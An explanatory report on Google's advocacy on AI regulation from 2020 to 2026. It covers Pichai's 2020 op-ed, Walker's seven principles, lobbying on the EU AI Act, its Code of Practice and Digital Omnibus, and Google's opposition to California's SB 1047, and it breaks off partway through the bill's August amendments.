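# Google's advocacy on AI regulation, 2020 to 2026

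## What kind of AI regulation did Google ask for between 2020 and 2024?

Google is one of the largest developers of artificial intelligence, so AI laws directly affect what it can build and sell. Since January 2020, its leaders have publicly asked governments to regulate the technology. Lawmakers have since passed or proposed such rules, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most capable models. Google lobbied on both, and in June 2026 it proposed a new regulator for the United States. It had set out its general position earlier, mainly in a 2020 newspaper article and a list of seven principles published in 2024.

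### Who speaks for the company

Sundar Pichai and Kent Walker have set out most of Google's policy in public. Pichai is chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, and Walker is president of global affairs at both. According to Google's staff profile *Kent Walker*, he joined in 2006 and oversees the company's engagement with governments around the world. Below them, Google set up a US Federal Affairs team in 2024 to handle the administration, Congress and think tanks together, according to PPC Land.

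A company of Google's size reaches lawmakers through public statements, such as op-eds, speeches and blog posts, and through letters to legislators about particular bills. It also submits written comments when government agencies consult on drafts, and pays dues to trade associations, which lobby for many firms at once and may take positions that no single member would take under its own name. Public statements are the easiest to find and the least binding, and nearly everything Google said about AI law in general terms reached the public through them.

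### The op-ed of January 2020

On 20 January 2020, the Financial Times published Pichai's article "Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI", Deccan Herald reported. He had become head of Alphabet the month before, and 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* (2020) treated the article as his first big public move in the job.

Pichai began with earlier inventions that had brought harm along with their benefits, citing the internal combustion engine and the internet. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *Google CEO says it's time to regulate AI*, he said the internet had connected people everywhere but also made it easier for misinformation to spread. He said AI could also cause harm, through deepfakes (video or audio clips manipulated with AI) and "nefarious" uses of facial recognition.

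He then turned to who should deal with such harms. Companies like Google, he wrote in a sentence quoted by WARC, could not simply build new technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used". IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, quoted him as saying that some of the problems ahead were ones that "no one company or industry can solve alone". He concluded that AI is too important not to regulate and that the only open question is how, a position Google has repeated ever since.

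Pichai answered that existing law should play a large role, and he made the same case in a speech in Brussels on the day the article appeared. *A.I. needs to be regulated* (Drozdiak, 2020) reported that he saw the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law, and the rules for medical devices such as AI-assisted heart monitors as strong foundations in their own fields. For self-driving cars, he accepted that governments would have to write new rules.

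Pichai also wanted regulation to be proportionate, which meant weighing potential harms against social benefits. This limits how far rules should go, because the good that a delayed or abandoned product would have done counts against regulating it. Biometric Update's *Google CEO backs facial biometrics moratorium and calls for AI regulation* reports that he thought the biggest risk might be failing to let AI advance, and so missing its potential to improve billions of lives. He asked for international alignment as well, with global standards based on an agreement about core values.

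Pichai ended his case by citing Google's own conduct. In 2018 the company had published AI Principles, in which it pledged not to use AI for weapons, for surveillance that violates international norms or in ways that go against human rights. He described how Google put these principles into practice with tests for unfair bias, open-source tools and independent human-rights assessments. According to Fierce Electronics' *Google CEO calls for regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*, he wanted government regulation to add to such company principles, not replace them. He also offered Google to regulators as a "helpful and engaged partner".

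Google soon made this argument formally in its response to a draft memorandum on AI regulation from the US Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. Google cited Pichai's article and said a regulatory framework should consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability.

### Brussels, the same day

The speech was timed to come shortly before the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a white paper on AI that February. Bloomberg had obtained a draft that included possible binding requirements for developers in "high-risk sectors" such as healthcare and transport. Pichai spoke at Bruegel, an economic think tank, at an event titled *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI* (2020). He was also scheduled to meet Margrethe Vestager that day. She was the commissioner in charge of both the AI plans and EU competition policy, and had fined Google more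 than 8 billion euros in antitrust cases. Alphabet was contesting the fines.

Most of the speech made the same points as the article. *Google owner calls for 'proportionate approach' to AI regulation* (Foo and Chalmers, 2020) reported that he thought a proportionate approach mattered most in areas that are both high risk and high value, and that rules should differ by sector.

Pichai went further on facial recognition. The Commission's draft raised the possibility of banning the technology in public places for up to five years, to give the EU time to work out how to prevent abuses. Pichai said that governments should tackle the matter "sooner rather than later" and provide a framework. ARY News' *Google CEO backs temporary ban on facial-recognition technology* drew on a Reuters report that took this as support for the ban. Rights activists praised him. SC Media's *Alphabet CEO supports EU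 push to temporarily ban facial recognition in public* reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disagreed and cautioned against giving up a technology that could help reunite missing children with their families. Google had less to lose from a pause because its cloud business was already declining to sell general-purpose facial recognition while it worked out policies and safeguards.

### How people took it

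Much of the press was sceptical. A Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) called regulation the hottest trend among Silicon Valley executives, so long as it came "on their terms". Associated Press' *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020) noted that Pichai had offered no specific proposals and suggested that the company might be hoping to head off a broad EU crackdown. Battelle Media's *Sundar Pichai in the FT* (2020) focused on the choice of newspaper. It argued that a paywalled article published on an American public holiday would never go viral, but that Wall Street reads the Financial Times and it was an ordinary working day in Europe. It added that governments had so far shown almost no ability to regulate technology, so Google risked little by taking a principled position.

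Pichai asked for new rules on self-driving cars and a framework for facial recognition, and he accepted the GDPR, a strict law with real penalties, as a base to build on. These requests show that he wanted some regulation, but there is some merit to the criticism that he wanted it on terms that suited Google. Alphabet owns Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, which needs laws that permit its vehicles on the road as much as it fears laws that restrict them. For the systems at the centre of Google's business, Pichai mostly pointed to rules that already existed.

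The complaint about missing detail became somewhat weaker when Google later published *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated paper that quotes Pichai's line. Google wrote that "while self-regulation is vital, it is not enough," and made twelve recommendations. It wanted regulation sector by sector, with health agencies judging medical AI and energy regulators judging AI in the power grid, arguing that nobody regulates mathematics or biology as a whole. It wanted regulators to grade risk by likelihood as well as severity, so that a catastrophic but very unlikely harm could still count as high risk. It also wanted AI held to the standard of the human or machine process it replaces, arguing that a demand for perfection could keep out a system that does better than current practice.

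In the same paper, Google accepted that someone should assess and document an AI product's risks before launch, with deeper analysis for riskier products. It argued that the organisation deploying the system should do this, because only the deployer knows what the system is for. Google compared the supplier of a multi-purpose component to a brickmaker, who cannot predict every building that customers will put up. Suppliers would give general information about how their components were built and what their limits were. For audits before launch, Google preferred independent checks of a company's governance procedures, and it warned against compulsory disclosure of training data. Google sells multi-purpose components to other businesses, so this division of responsibility would have put much of the legal work on its customers.

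### Seven principles and five bills

By 2024 the setting had changed. Chatbots had brought AI to a mass public, the EU had adopted its AI Act, and American states were considering hundreds of AI bills. On 26 June of that year Walker (2024), in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, extended the old slogan: AI was too important not to regulate, "and too important not to regulate well". His seven principles were these:

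1. Support responsible innovation. Walker backed a call by a group of senators for more public spending on both AI research and safeguards, and argued that technical progress itself makes systems safer.
2. Focus on outputs. Regulators should act on what AI systems produce, and should not try to manage the fast-changing techniques behind them.
3. Strike a sound copyright balance. Fair use and similar exceptions should let developers learn from publicly available data, while website owners should be able to opt out of AI training through machine-readable tools.
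4. Plug gaps in existing laws. Anything illegal without AI is illegal with it, so lawmakers should look for what current law misses and avoid duplicating the rest.
5. Empower existing agencies. There is no "Department of Engines", Walker wrote, and a general-purpose technology needs no department of its own. Every agency should learn to deal with AI in its own field.
6. Adopt a hub-and-spoke model. A central body of technical experts, for example at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would advise the agencies that oversee banking, medicine, transport and so on.
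7. Strive for alignment. Regulation should be national in scope and match international standards where possible, in contrast to the more than 600 bills then before state legislatures.

Several of these restate Google's 2020 position that existing law should come first, sector regulators should oversee AI, and rules should match across borders. The fifth and sixth also resemble a more recent request. In June 2023, Google urged the federal government to keep AI oversight spread across several agencies (Tech Policy Press, 2023). Copyright had become pressing because companies were now training language models on much of the public web. The greatest change was in what regulation would target. Pichai had written mainly about uses of AI, such as face recognition or driving. When Walker wrote, legislators "from Connecticut to California" were drafting laws, some of which covered the development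 of the models themselves, and his seventh principle called for intervention "at points of actual harm, not blanket research inhibitors". He asked Congress to fill gaps in the law but did not identify any in his list.

Walker also endorsed five bills mentioned in a policy roadmap that the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group had published the month before. PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* named two of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act. The roadmap's chapters on innovation and the workforce name three more, which are very probably the rest of Walker's five: the CREATE AI Act, the Small Business Technological Advancement Act and the Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act.

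The content of these bills says a good deal about the kind of law Google was ready to support by name.

| Bill | Main purpose in the senators' roadmap |
|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Authorise a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Fund "grand challenge" programmes on hard technical problems |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | Fund similar programmes, on the model of government and private innovation prizes |
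| Small Business Technological Advancement Act | Make clear that federally backed small-business loans can pay for software and cloud services |
| Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act | Have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure the effect of automation on jobs |

All five bills would spend money, collect data or widen access to the technology. As the senators described them, none would require a company to do anything before it trains or releases a model. Two were among seven AI bills endorsed by TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, so Google did not risk conflict with the rest of its industry by supporting them. Congress did not pass the Future of AI Innovation Act, and senators tried again with the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

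### Regulating outputs, not inputs

Walker's second principle, which Google came to sum up as regulating outputs, not inputs, mattered most for the fights that followed. An example of an output rule is the law in many countries that a bank may not refuse a loan because of the applicant's race. As Google observed in its recommendations, the law is the same whether a loan officer or an algorithm makes the decision. The regulator can look at who was refused without knowing how the software works. An input rule governs how developers build a model. For example, a law might impose safety duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps used to measure training computation), whatever the model later does. SB 1047 used a threshold of this sort.

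Walker argued for the first kind because it ties rules to real problems. Techniques change quickly, so a rule about techniques may soon fail to cover the problem it was written for, and a broad one may stop useful, harmless research. The threshold example partly supports him. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computation, so a fixed threshold can catch a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one.

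The main objection to regulating outputs is that such rules usually take effect after the harm, when someone can sue or a regulator can impose a fine. That works tolerably well for a biased loan decision, which a court can correct, but badly if a model gives someone decisive help with a biological weapon, or if its developer has published it for anyone to download and can no longer withdraw it. In such cases the check has to come before release. The demand for early checks extended beyond catastrophic risks. In the same week as Walker's post, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, published a scorecard for AI bills. According to PYMNTS, the scorecard's criteria included compulsory tests and impact assessments.

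Google's earlier answer, a risk assessment by the deployer, only partly addresses this point. A deployer can judge whether a hiring tool suits its own staff, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen is in the underlying model, whoever deploys it, and the developer is best placed to look for it. Still, the word "outputs" in the second principle leaves more room for testing than either side tended to admit. A tester who asks an unreleased model for dangerous instructions and reads the replies is examining outputs. Read narrowly, the second principle rules out laws on training methods but allows compulsory tests of this kind. The seventh principle, which refers to "points of actual harm", seems to exclude them.

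Walker later moved towards early testing for the most capable systems. In a *Scaling Laws* discussion of Google's June 2026 white paper (Frazier and Walker, 2026), he still objected to thresholds set in FLOP, but he now wanted common standards and tests based on what a model can do. He named chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks among those to look for.

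## What did Google seek from the EU's AI rules?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Google has since lobbied on the Act, the code that fills in its details and the 2026 amendments. Google's main concern at first, which it had already raised in its recommendations, was which company has to comply when one builds a general model and another puts it to a risky use.

### How the Act sorts AI

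The Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters as an example of a high-risk use. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter duties, mainly to disclose the use of AI, and most other systems, such as spam filters, carry almost none. A large language model does not fit this scheme because it has no single use, and the same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants. The 2021 draft left such models out. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes minutes showing that the Commission at first saw no need even to define them, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

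### One model, one hiring tool

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it. A retailer uses the model to rank applicants for shop jobs. The model has learned from its training data to mark down people with career gaps, many of whom are mothers. Lawmakers could place all the duties on the retailer, because it chose the high-risk use, or divide them between the retailer and the developer.

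| Duty | Law binds only the retailer | Law also binds the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Check the training data for bias | Retailer, which has never seen the data | Developer |
| Document the model's workings and limits | Retailer, from whatever the developer will share | Developer, which must pass the information on |
| Test the rankings on real applications | Retailer | Retailer |
| Have a person review the rankings | Retailer | Retailer |
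| Correct the fault in the model | Nobody; the retailer can only work around it or stop using the model | Developer, for all its customers at once |

The retailer has plenty to do in both cases. The difference lies in the duties that need access to the model or its data.

### What Google asked for in 2022

Much of the public evidence about Google's lobbying on the Act comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels and published Schyns's report in February 2023. The group used freedom-of-information requests to obtain lobbying papers and minutes from EU bodies. It also collected the meeting records of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and interviewed about a dozen insiders and experts. The documents are good evidence of what Google wanted, but it is harder to establish what the lobbying achieved, and on that question the group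 is arguing a case. Google did not respond to the group's request for comment.

The dispute began in earnest in 2022, when France chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. France proposed that providers of general-purpose systems assess their own products against a lighter version of the high-risk rules. Google opposed this in public and in private. In April 2022 Marian Croak, its vice-president for responsible AI, told a Google-sponsored Politico conference that the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers "needs to be better distinguished". Schyns interprets this as a request that only companies adapting a model for a particular task have to comply.

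Google privately complained to the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers" (providers of general-purpose AI). In a paper submitted that July, Google added that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". It wrote that the Act's rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such systems.

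This argument has considerable merit where a duty depends on how the model is used. A developer cannot arrange for a person to review hiring decisions if it does not know that its model is being used to make them, and it cannot test a model for every task in every business. Microsoft and the US government made much the same argument to the Council.

But the argument does not apply to everything in the table above, because training data exist before any customer arrives, and only the provider can inspect them or retrain the model. Schyns objected that freeing the developers of the underlying models from responsibility "tears a massive hole in the regulation" and leaves people who suffer discrimination with little recourse. Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of smaller technology firms, saw no benefit for his members, because they would have to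 do the compliance work instead. Allied for Startups, a network whose sponsors include Google, disagreed, saying that many European start-ups would also have to comply as developers. It said it had formed its position with its members.

The Commission also told Google that a provider could avoid the duties by stating that its system cannot be used for high-risk purposes. According to minutes that Schyns cites, this worried Google, presumably because it sells general-purpose tools and did not want to turn away every customer in recruitment, lending or medicine.

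### ChatGPT and the final negotiations

In December 2022 the governments agreed that some high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to decide later which ones. Schyns counted this as a success for the industry's lobbying, and Google had asked for something similar. But some governments had argued from the start that the Act should not cover general-purpose AI at all, so the Council might have delayed the decision even without Google's lobbying.

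OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week earlier, and postponement soon became hard to defend. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to require providers of "foundation models", which others can adapt to many tasks, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

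*Byte by byte*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory in November 2023 during the negotiations, describes Google's response. In a paper sent to member states that September, Google wrote that the law should cover only "the most capable foundation models", and only when someone used them for a high-risk purpose. It called copyright disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement", objected to reporting on environmental impact and wanted transparency duties to apply only to deepfakes, which would have left out most chatbots. In October, Google urged negotiators to reject a special tier they were considering for the most advanced models, with checks by independent auditors. Google compared the approach to regulating the details of how a car is made instead of running crash tests.

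The comparison to car crash tests restates Google's argument for regulating outputs rather than inputs, but it does not support Google's argument about deployers. A carmaker is responsible for how its car performs in a crash test, and the test takes place before anyone buys the car. By the same reasoning, a developer should test its model before release, whatever its customers plan to do with it.

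Social Europe published an accusation that technology companies had privately resisted "any form" of regulation of foundation models. This somewhat overstates Google's position, because in its September paper Google accepted rules for the most capable models in high-risk uses. Google still wanted those rules tied to how a model was used, which was the point in dispute.

### What the meeting counts can show

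Corporate Europe Observatory supported its case by publicising figures on lobbyists' access to MEPs. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 lobby meetings on AI, of which 565 were with business interests (391 with companies and 174 with trade associations). Google had 28 meetings, more than anyone else, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14.

The total of 565 meetings is approximate. The group's announcement, carried by PYMNTS, described them as meetings on the AI Act, but the researchers had included any meeting whose description mentioned AI, so some were probably about other matters. However, the true number of contacts could well be higher, because most MEPs could choose whether to report their meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report any.

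The Commission's records for 2023 show a stronger imbalance. Companies and trade associations had 84 of the 97 meetings on AI with commissioners and their closest staff. Google alone had ten, and all civil society groups together had twelve.

Access on this scale gives a company many chances to make its case, but meeting counts don't measure how often it succeeded. Google had more recorded meetings on AI with the Parliament than any other lobbyist did, yet the Parliament voted for firm duties on foundation models.

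### What the final Act required

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law the following year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, describes a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models by what they can do. Providers must keep technical documentation and give businesses that build on a model the information they need to comply. Emirates 24/7's *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns* mentions two more duties, publishing a summary of the training content and complying with EU copyright law. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has it. Providers of these models must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

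In the hiring example, then, the law gives the developer duties for the model and the retailer duties for the hiring tool. The retailer's duties can be heavier than the word "deployer" suggests, because a business that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

Google won an important point, that a general-purpose model does not count as high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk purpose. It lost several others. Negotiators created a tier for advanced models, which Google had asked them to reject, and kept a form of disclosure about training data. The transparency rules also cover more than deepfakes. The duty to mark AI-generated content applies to text as well as images, video and sound, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into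 force, amending the AI Act*.

Corporate Europe Observatory later wrote that the December deal had severely weakened most of the binding duties on these models. That may be right, since the Parliament had asked for more. But France, Germany and Italy, which vote in the Council, had also resisted strict rules for foundation models, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Their resistance makes it difficult to tell how much Google influenced the final compromise.

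### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties on model providers only in general terms, so the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write a Code of Practice that would set them out in detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Drafting began in September 2024, with about 1,000 participants.

In a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, Google complained that other participants in the drafting "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published that April by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It reports that model providers, including Google, attended special workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while civil society groups mostly had to submit questions through an online tool and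 vote for the ones they wanted answered. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with workshops for only one group. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence. He told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all.

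In a paper to member states, Google argued that the text should move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must assess to a list of optional ones. It also opposed a duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought or borrowed from others, saying this would "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright law. CEOInterviews' *J. Walker on economic competitiveness* quotes Walker as saying that a draft had taken "something of a wrong turn". He also warned of heavy bureaucratic review and new openings for cyber attacks.

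The third draft moved discrimination to the optional list. Providers would have to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it arose specifically from the model's most advanced capabilities. The copyright check became a "reasonable effort" to obtain adequate information. The first change matters a lot for the retailer in the example, because the developer would have less reason to look for the bias that spoils the rankings.

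The case that Google's EU lobbying had influence looks strongest in this episode. The request was narrow, and the text changed soon afterwards in exactly the way Google wanted. Google also had plausible leverage, because a voluntary code has little effect if the main developers refuse to sign it, and Google had cast doubt on whether it would. However, Microsoft made the discrimination request in identical words, which suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source. Meta was also threatening to stay out, the US government had written to the Commission to oppose the Code, and the Commission itself had promised to avoid extra burdens. Companies as a group probably did influence the text, but the documents do not show how much Google contributed.

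Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, which Kroet (2025) attributes to Walker, the company said that the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals than the first. It remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, citing departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign. Signing helps a company show how it complies, but according to the European Parliament briefing, only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a company has met its duties. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models.

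### From compliance to simplification

Once the rules were in place, Google turned to the wider burden of EU regulation. On 1 October 2025, at a Politico summit in Brussels, Walker said that the EU had adopted more than 100 new regulations for the digital economy since 2019. He repeated that governments should oversee outputs, not inputs, and apply existing law first. He cited estimates that up to 83% of Chinese companies used generative AI, against about 14% adoption in Europe. That gap may have many causes besides regulation.

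The Commission was then preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Walker called it an encouraging step, provided it brought "meaningful simplifications" and took account of "all sizes of business". The second condition seems to be a request that large firms such as Google get relief too. He urged his audience to send the Commission their views before the consultation closed two weeks later.

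Walker returned to the subject in Dublin on 9 February 2026, at an event Google organised with the Institute of International and European Affairs. Ireland was due to take over the Council presidency that July, and he wanted it to push simplification further. The Currency quoted him as saying that the newer technology rules "have lots of open questions" about how to interpret them. *Google's Kent Walker Talks AI, Competition, Digital Regulation* (Reisinger, 2026) reports that he said EU leaders had a duty to streamline regulation and act as a force for growth.

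Google's lobbying budget grew as well. An October 2025 count by the two campaign groups, reported by AppleInsider, put Google's declared spending on EU lobbying at €4.5 million a year, less than half of Meta's €10 million. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which uses register data from May 2026, shows Google's budget up by €1 million on the year before. If the increase started from the earlier figure, Google now declares about €5.5 million. These figures cover all its EU lobbying, including on competition and advertising. Companies declare their own spending in broad bands, and the campaigners use the lowest value of each band, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, so the real sum may be higher.

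### Did Google write the Omnibus?

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the Omnibus with the industry's lobbying papers and concluded that the Commission had adopted key messages from Google, Microsoft, Meta and their associations.

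In August 2025 Google sent the German government a paper on people's right under the GDPR to see the data that a company holds on them. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse a request, or charge for it, if answering would take "a disproportionate effort". The Commission proposed to let them do so if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than data protection. Both changes would amend the same article and make refusal easier, but only Google's would let a company turn down an honest request because answering it took too much effort.

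A request from DigitalEurope, a trade association that includes Google, matches the Commission's proposal more closely. It asked the EU to clarify that data with names replaced by codes are not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone, and the Commission proposed nearly that. The similarity does not prove that the request influenced the Commission, because officials may have reached the same view themselves or heard it from someone else. For at least one proposal, to loosen the rules on automated decisions, the two groups themselves think that insurers, more than technology companies, were decisive.

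The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited Google to respond. The Centre's *EU* page records no reply from Google. DigitalEurope (2026) replied in February and welcomed the chance to clarify its positions.

### Where the law stands

Lawmakers separated the package's AI proposals from its data protection proposals, which were still under negotiation when White & Case described the amended AI law in the summer of 2026. The Parliament approved the AI part in June, and it took effect on 27 July. Most duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2028. The law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Google is unlikely to have sought another of the changes,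 which gives the Commission's AI Office more power over general-purpose AI providers' own systems and over AI in very large search engines.

A practical reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. In his Brussels speech, Walker had asked for simpler rules in general terms but not mentioned postponing this part of the Act.

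Opinions differ on how much the amendments weaken the law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the original package an unprecedented attack on digital rights, referring largely to its data protection proposals. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, described the changes to it as "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only gained more time. Her reading fits the AI part of the text better, since most of the high-risk duties remain and will simply start later.

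The delay gives the retailer with the hiring tool until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules. But the duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. In the dispute that began in 2022, Google had wanted to leave those duties to companies like the retailer.

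## Why did Google object to California's SB 1047, and what did it do about the law that followed?

In Europe, Google had argued that the company putting a model to a risky use should carry most of the legal duties. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a California bill, SB 1047, that placed those duties on the developer. It covered only catastrophic harm from models more expensive than any then in use. Google opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later Newsom signed a milder Wiener bill, SB 53. Google's position on SB 53 is much harder to establish.

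### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of computing power costing more than $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much computing power, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June text. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

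The developer of such a model would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training, setting out the tests it would run and the conditions for shutting the model down;
- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down the copies it controlled;
- assess the finished model, add safeguards, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained;
- hire outside auditors to check its compliance;
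- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours;
- let employees take their concerns to the authorities without retaliation.

SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off. Google both develops models and rents out computing power, so it could have faced both sets of rules.

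The state attorney general would enforce the bill in court. The June text capped penalties at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for any later one. For a model with $200 million in such costs, the caps would be $20 million and $60 million. The final text kept the percentages but applied them to the market price of the computing power used in training. If that made up $150 million of the $200 million, the caps would fall to $15 million and $45 million. Fines of this size would hardly trouble Google. The June text also let the attorney general seek the deletion of a model after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, which could have cost the developer its whole investment.

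### Google's two objections

In a letter to lawmakers, Google claimed that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The article doesn't date the letter, but the article was published just before a committee vote on 15 August 2024, so Google was writing about the bill before that month's amendments. Bensinger (2024), in *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*, attributed a very similar complaint to Meta, so either the two companies made similar arguments or one of the reports confused their letters.

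Google and Meta also argued that the rules targeted developers when they should focus on people who exploit AI systems to do harm, Newsday reported after a committee vote on 2 July. Six days earlier, Walker had published his seven principles, which included a call to regulate outputs.

The first objection was weak as a warning that companies would leave. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. A developer could therefore escape it only by giving up customers in the world's fifth-largest economy. Wiener told start-up founders that a similar exodus predicted over California's 2018 privacy law never came.

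The objection is stronger as a claim about how strict the bill was. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the bill's, so the AI Act covers more models. But industry and free-market groups argued in a joint letter, published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, that some of California's requirements went further than Europe's. For example, the AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to build in a means of shutting them down, as SB 1047 would have.

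The objection about misuse challenged the purpose of the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which accuses opponents of several false claims, treats this one as a genuine disagreement about where to regulate. The Assembly committee answered it by quoting the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Punishing the culprit is also a poor remedy at this scale, because someone who attacks a power grid probably couldn't pay for $500 million of damage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that the bill would merely hold technology firms to the standard that applies to nearly all other American products.

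Google barely mentioned whistleblower protections in its letter, according to The Markup, and declined to comment on the subject.

### What the trade associations argued

The California Chamber of Commerce led a business coalition against the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group whose backers include Google, campaigned separately. TechNet, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also opposed the bill. These groups made more detailed arguments than the press reported from Google's letter, and Google may not have agreed with every argument.

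The California Chamber rightly complained about an exemption in an early version of the bill. The exemption was for models that would have no hazardous capabilities, but developers had to establish this before training, when there was nothing to test. The chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June, so that every covered model would need an assessment after training.

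The chamber also said that developers might be liable for uses of their models "over which they have no control", and that this would discourage them from releasing models openly. In response, the committee narrowed the shutdown rule to exclude modified copies held by other people. But its own analysis partly supported the chamber's argument. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned (trained further on new data), unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. It compared these with OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training, can begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee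 a model's safety against so much later modification.

This problem mattered most for models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. Google had less at stake than Meta because it offered its most capable models only as a service, which let it monitor their use and withdraw them.

The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill exposed "new model developers" to severe penalties and required them to invest heavily. Brookings replied that the bill placed no duties on developers below the cost threshold, which would exclude small firms and academics. A new company able to spend $100 million on a single training run could presumably afford to test the model. Start-ups below the threshold might still suffer indirectly if larger companies stopped releasing models for them to build on.

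The argument for national rules was the hardest for Wiener to dismiss. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), the coalition urged legislators to support a national approach and avoid fragmented rules. Wiener said he too would prefer one strong federal law but had no confidence that Congress would pass it, and Congress has not done so since.

### What the August amendments changed

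Wiener rewrote parts of the bill in August, relying partly on advice from Anthropic, a developer in which both Google and Amazon had invested. The amendments dealt with several complaints:

- **Guarantees of safety.** Critics had claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe. The bill had asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The new wording required "reasonable care", a standard with hundreds of years of case law behind it.
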